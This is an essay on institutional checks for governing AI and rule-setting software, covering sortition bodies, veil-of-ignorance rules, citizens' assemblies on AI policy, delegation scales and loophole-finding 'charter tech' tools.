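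Elster therefore preferred conventions that meet only to write a constitution and then dissolve. Their members still have personal and party interests, but they have less reason to enlarge an institution they won't belong to. By the same reasoning, a software supplier shouldn't write the rules for when it may update its tool, since it would probably leave itself plenty of discretion.

This separation can waste experience. In 1791 the members of France's Constituent Assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature, so newcomers had to run a constitution they hadn't written. A supplier also knows which updates are urgent and which rules its software can't implement. It could publicly give evidence to the rule-writers without having a vote.

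### Rules that hide who will benefit

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule looked for ways to make self-interest less useful to people who do have power. In a 2001 article he described veil-of-ignorance rules, which leave decision-makers unsure who will gain or lose from their decision. The name comes from John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Vermeule's rules create a little of that ignorance in real institutions. For example, the 27th Amendment to the US Constitution delays changes in congressional pay until after the next House election, when some of the members who voted for them may have lost their seats.

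Delayed effect would limit update power. Suppose a change to a scoring rule is worth an amount g to an operator if it helps the operator's side, and costs the operator g if it helps the other. If the operator predicts correctly with probability p which side the change will help, its expected gain is

p × g − (1 − p) × g = (2p − 1) × g

An operator who can see today's ratings and is right 90% of the time expects to gain 0.8g. If the change can't take effect for a year and the operator's forecast is right only 60% of the time, the expected gain falls to 0.2g. For an operator who only wants the tool to work better, the delay just postpones the improvement.

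Another veil rule requires rules to apply to every subject alike. Under it, X could not have set a stricter test for notes on topics it chose, though it would also have lost the test where it was useful.

A veil of ignorance does little when the people writing the rules have interests that stay the same over time. A company that sells AI models today will probably still be selling them next year, so it can predict well enough which rules would benefit it. Vermeule also acknowledged that veils have drawbacks. People who don't know whom a rule will affect may lack the information to write it well, and may have little reason to put in the effort.

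### Separate bodies chosen by lot

In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013), Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator, proposes dividing lawmaking among several groups of randomly chosen citizens. His model is ancient Athens, where one body chosen by lot prepared business for the assembly and others judged court cases. The design could be a small addition to an existing system or replace a legislative chamber. It has six kinds of body, all chosen by lot except the Interest Panels, which are made up of volunteers. Each would take a particular power away from the operator or sponsor of a steering tool.

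| Body | Task | Power it would take over |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Chooses the topics | Setting the question |
| Interest Panels | Propose drafts | Deciding which options get in |
| Review Panels | Turn the drafts into a final proposal | Wording the options |
| Policy Jury | Hears both sides and votes | Setting aside the answer |
| Rules Council | Sets the procedures for all the bodies | Choosing and changing the aggregation rule |
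| Oversight Council | Hears complaints and supervises staff | Judging complaints about the operator |

The separation also addresses a problem within groups. According to Participedia, one dilemma Bouricius wants to resolve is that discussion helps people solve problems but can also lead to polarisation and groupthink. The Review Panels that write a proposal therefore discuss it at length, while separate jurors hear the arguments and decide by secret vote whether to approve it, without debating each other.

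Choosing members at random makes a council hard to pack. If 20% of residents strongly support a tool's operator, the chance that they hold a majority on a randomly chosen council of 50 is less than one in a million. But newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition*, a summary of the design, explains that the Agenda Council would be drawn from interested people, who would serve three years for a salary. If the operator's supporters are three times as likely as other residents to put their names forward, they make up about 43% of the pool, and their chance of a majority rises to about one in eight. Organisers can correct for age or region, but they would have trouble correcting for loyalty to the operator because they can't see it.

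Staff would also have influence, because they are one of the Agenda Council's sources of ideas and they stay on when the members leave. If they used an AI system to sort the public's suggestions, the system's designer would have some of the agenda power that the council was supposed to take over.

### What should an assembly on AI decide?

Several people have proposed citizens' assemblies to write rules for AI itself. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for the idea. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. In September 2026 they called for an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

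In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player can take a smaller, safer reward alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each lab, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down while the other races is worth 0. A lab should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, so the labs need assurance about each other more than they need coercion.

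Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. But these evaluators cannot reassure a rival lab or government if the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they judge by. A lab that sets its own safety threshold both writes the rule and lives under it, and Rousseau wanted to separate those roles.

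Frazier proposes instead that a council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot for two-year terms, select three constitutions for AI models. Labs, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. To win federal contracts, a company would have to train its model on one of the three. The council would not draft constitutions itself, so it could choose only from those submitted. If every lab's draft left the lab free to change the model later, any alternative would have to come from a research organisation or the public.

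Xiyue is more sceptical about assemblies making technical decisions. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that assemblies are well suited to stating what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because that requires speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. An assembly could set limits for emergencies in advance and let officials act within them.

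These views conflict less than they seem to. An assembly could decide what risk is acceptable while evaluators measure whether a model exceeds it. However, somebody has to translate "acceptable risk" into a test that a model can pass or fail, and that person has a good deal of power. The assembly should at least see a few worked cases and their results before it approves the test.

### Who pays, briefs and supplies the software?

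An assembly may be formally independent and still depend on the companies it is supposed to check. Landemore's earlier plan, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), shows how this could happen. It proposes a global consultation in three stages. Because time may be short, the first stage would use AI companies' own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and who should govern it. People would then deliberate with each other online, and local and national assemblies would follow, leading to a global one. Landemore asks the companies for resources, and governments and the United Nations for public funding and official standing.

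Landemore accepts that the models are not neutral. The plan cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society. Landemore prefers using several models to one, so that their disagreements are recorded, but a few labs would still control them all. These companies also have an obvious stake in the question of who should govern AI. The later stages could replace the first draft, but by then it would have set the terms of the discussion. Publishing the answers, with personal details removed, would let outsiders write a competing draft before the second stage began.

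In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the council's three-month training, and a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would probably vet it. The agency would also assess every candidate constitution and could suggest amendments. It would have no vote, but it would control most of the information the members received. *Democratic AI is Possible* recommends asking whether information also comes from a wide range of the public and from the people most affected. The training could give critics of the industry as many hours as industry experts.

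Taiwan tried a smaller version in 2024, when the government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent deepfake advertisements, then chose 447 people to deliberate in tables of ten. Tang says that AI only facilitated, and that participants had to persuade the other nine people at their table before an idea could advance. That rule limits the software's influence over which ideas advance. But the ministry convened the assembly, and Tang says it now convenes one for every category of AI risk, so the government presumably decides what counts as a category.

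A smaller organisation would probably use a ready-made kit. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community and global assemblies, is designing one with the public in open workshops. The kit's standard questions could be used in hundreds of meetings, so it matters that local organisers can change them.

A body can take money from AI companies and still be independent of them. The danger is greatest if a company can withdraw its money after a decision it dislikes. To reduce this risk, a public body could collect a fixed levy from AI companies and commit several years' funding in advance.

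### How much power to hand over

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for how much decision-making power an authority has given to a democratic process. Applied to the council's road decisions, it would look like this:

| Level | What residents' decisions do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the council decides alone |
| 1 | Inform the council, which interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Take effect unless the council amends or vetoes them under a procedure fixed in advance |
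| 3 | Bind the council, if they are feasible and within the remit |
| 4 | Bind the council, and the process starts automatically, for instance for every road costing over £5 million |
| 5 | Also settle when and how such processes run, through bodies that check each other |

The paper places Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. It would have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles. By the same standard, OpenAI's Model Spec consultation was also at level 1, because the company's staff reviewed every proposal.

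A higher level takes power from the sponsor but can give more to the designer. At level 1, a councillor who notices that a summary is slanted can disregard it, but at level 3 the slanted result becomes the decision. The paper warns against moving up before a process is good enough and lists checks, including whether participants were well informed, whether the process resists manipulation and whether outside watchdogs exist. For steering tools, I would add that no result should bind anyone until an independent judge can hear complaints about the software.

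### Software that looks for loopholes

Even carefully written rules can have effects their writers didn't expect. Forethought proposes "charter tech", AI tools that help people understand how governance rules will work in practice. Its main example is an analyser that would read a constitution or policy and model who has power, what incentives they face and how information reaches them. The analyser would then forecast how the rules might fail, look for ways people could abuse them, and suggest safer versions that keep the writers' intent.

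Suppose a tool's charter requires 30 days' notice of any update except an urgent repair, and another clause lets the operator decide what is urgent. The analyser might point out that the operator can avoid the notice period by calling any update urgent, and suggest that the Oversight Council confirm each emergency within a week. A careful lawyer would find this loophole too, but might miss one that depends on six clauses in three documents.

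The same analysis would help an operator find loopholes to exploit. Forethought accepts that charter tech could help with corporate capture or even coups, and wants it to be transparent and widely available. The analyser's designer could also train it to overlook clauses that favour the designer. Rule-writers could run the charter through analysers from several companies and plant a few known loopholes to see which each one misses. Forethought also suggests testing forecasts against what happens in communities that change their rules often, such as open-source projects.

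### Who checks the checkers?

Each of these safeguards creates a new position of power. Someone has to appoint the judge, organise the lottery and write the rules for the Rules Council. If those people also need a check, someone has to design it, and the chain of checks either never ends or ends with someone nobody checks.

Rousseau noticed a version of this problem. People need public spirit to recognise good laws, but only good laws can give them that spirit. His lawgivers got around this by claiming that the gods had spoken to them, which a council can't do.

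OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the new body has no such overseer.

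One reply to the problem of who checks the checkers is that the checks can form a circle. Courts can overrule the Securities and Exchange Commission, and politicians appoint the judges but can't easily dismiss them, so nobody has the final say on everything. Suppose an abuse succeeds only if three bodies all allow it, and each has a 20% chance of being under an operator's influence. The chance that all three are under its influence is 0.8% if those chances are independent, but they won't be if the same company briefs all three. Checks also block good decisions. If each body independently rejects 10% of good decisions, and all three must approve, about 27% will be rejected.

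Another reply is to look for a voting rule that a group using it would not vote to replace, which the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call self-stable. But more than one rule can meet this test, so whoever chooses the starting rule can still decide which one the group keeps. Suppose a board of nine can decide by five votes or by six, and five members prefer the five-vote rule. If the board starts with that rule, it survives because only four members want to change it. If the board starts with the six-vote rule, that rule survives too, because five members want to change it but they need six votes.

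The most practical reply is that the first rules don't have to be perfect if people can revise them. Landemore points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But that correction often took more than a century, and people in power helped decide when it came. Revision works better on a schedule, for example if a tool's rules expire after two years unless a randomly chosen panel renews them. An operator who likes the rules then has to defend them, and participants who dislike them don't have to organise a campaign.

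The regress shows that designers influence every procedure, but some procedures leave them with much less power than others. Under some, an operator can keep an unfair cut-off without persuading anyone, while others might require the operator to convince an ombudsman this month and a panel of strangers next year.

### The cost in time and expertise

Suppose 2% of the bypass consultation's 10,000 participants complain and each complaint takes half an hour to judge. That is 100 hours of work, or nearly three weeks for one person. The judge could save much of that time by grouping identical complaints, such as the one shared by all 25 residents of Mill Lane.

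Rule-writers face a harder trade-off because the people who best understand a tool often work for the company that makes it. Without them, a panel may write rules the software can't follow, but a panel that relies on them may adopt their preferences without noticing. Hearing rival experts in public helps but takes longer. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be, especially if people invest in better ones.

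How much a group spends on writing rules and hearing complaints should depend on what is at stake and how easily people can leave. *Democratic AI is Possible* argues that the case for sharing power is strongest where a decision has large effects on people who can't avoid them. A national government that uses AI summaries to write laws could afford separate bodies for rules and complaints. A parish council asking where to put a bench could publish the summariser's instructions and ask the clerk of the next parish to hear any complaints.
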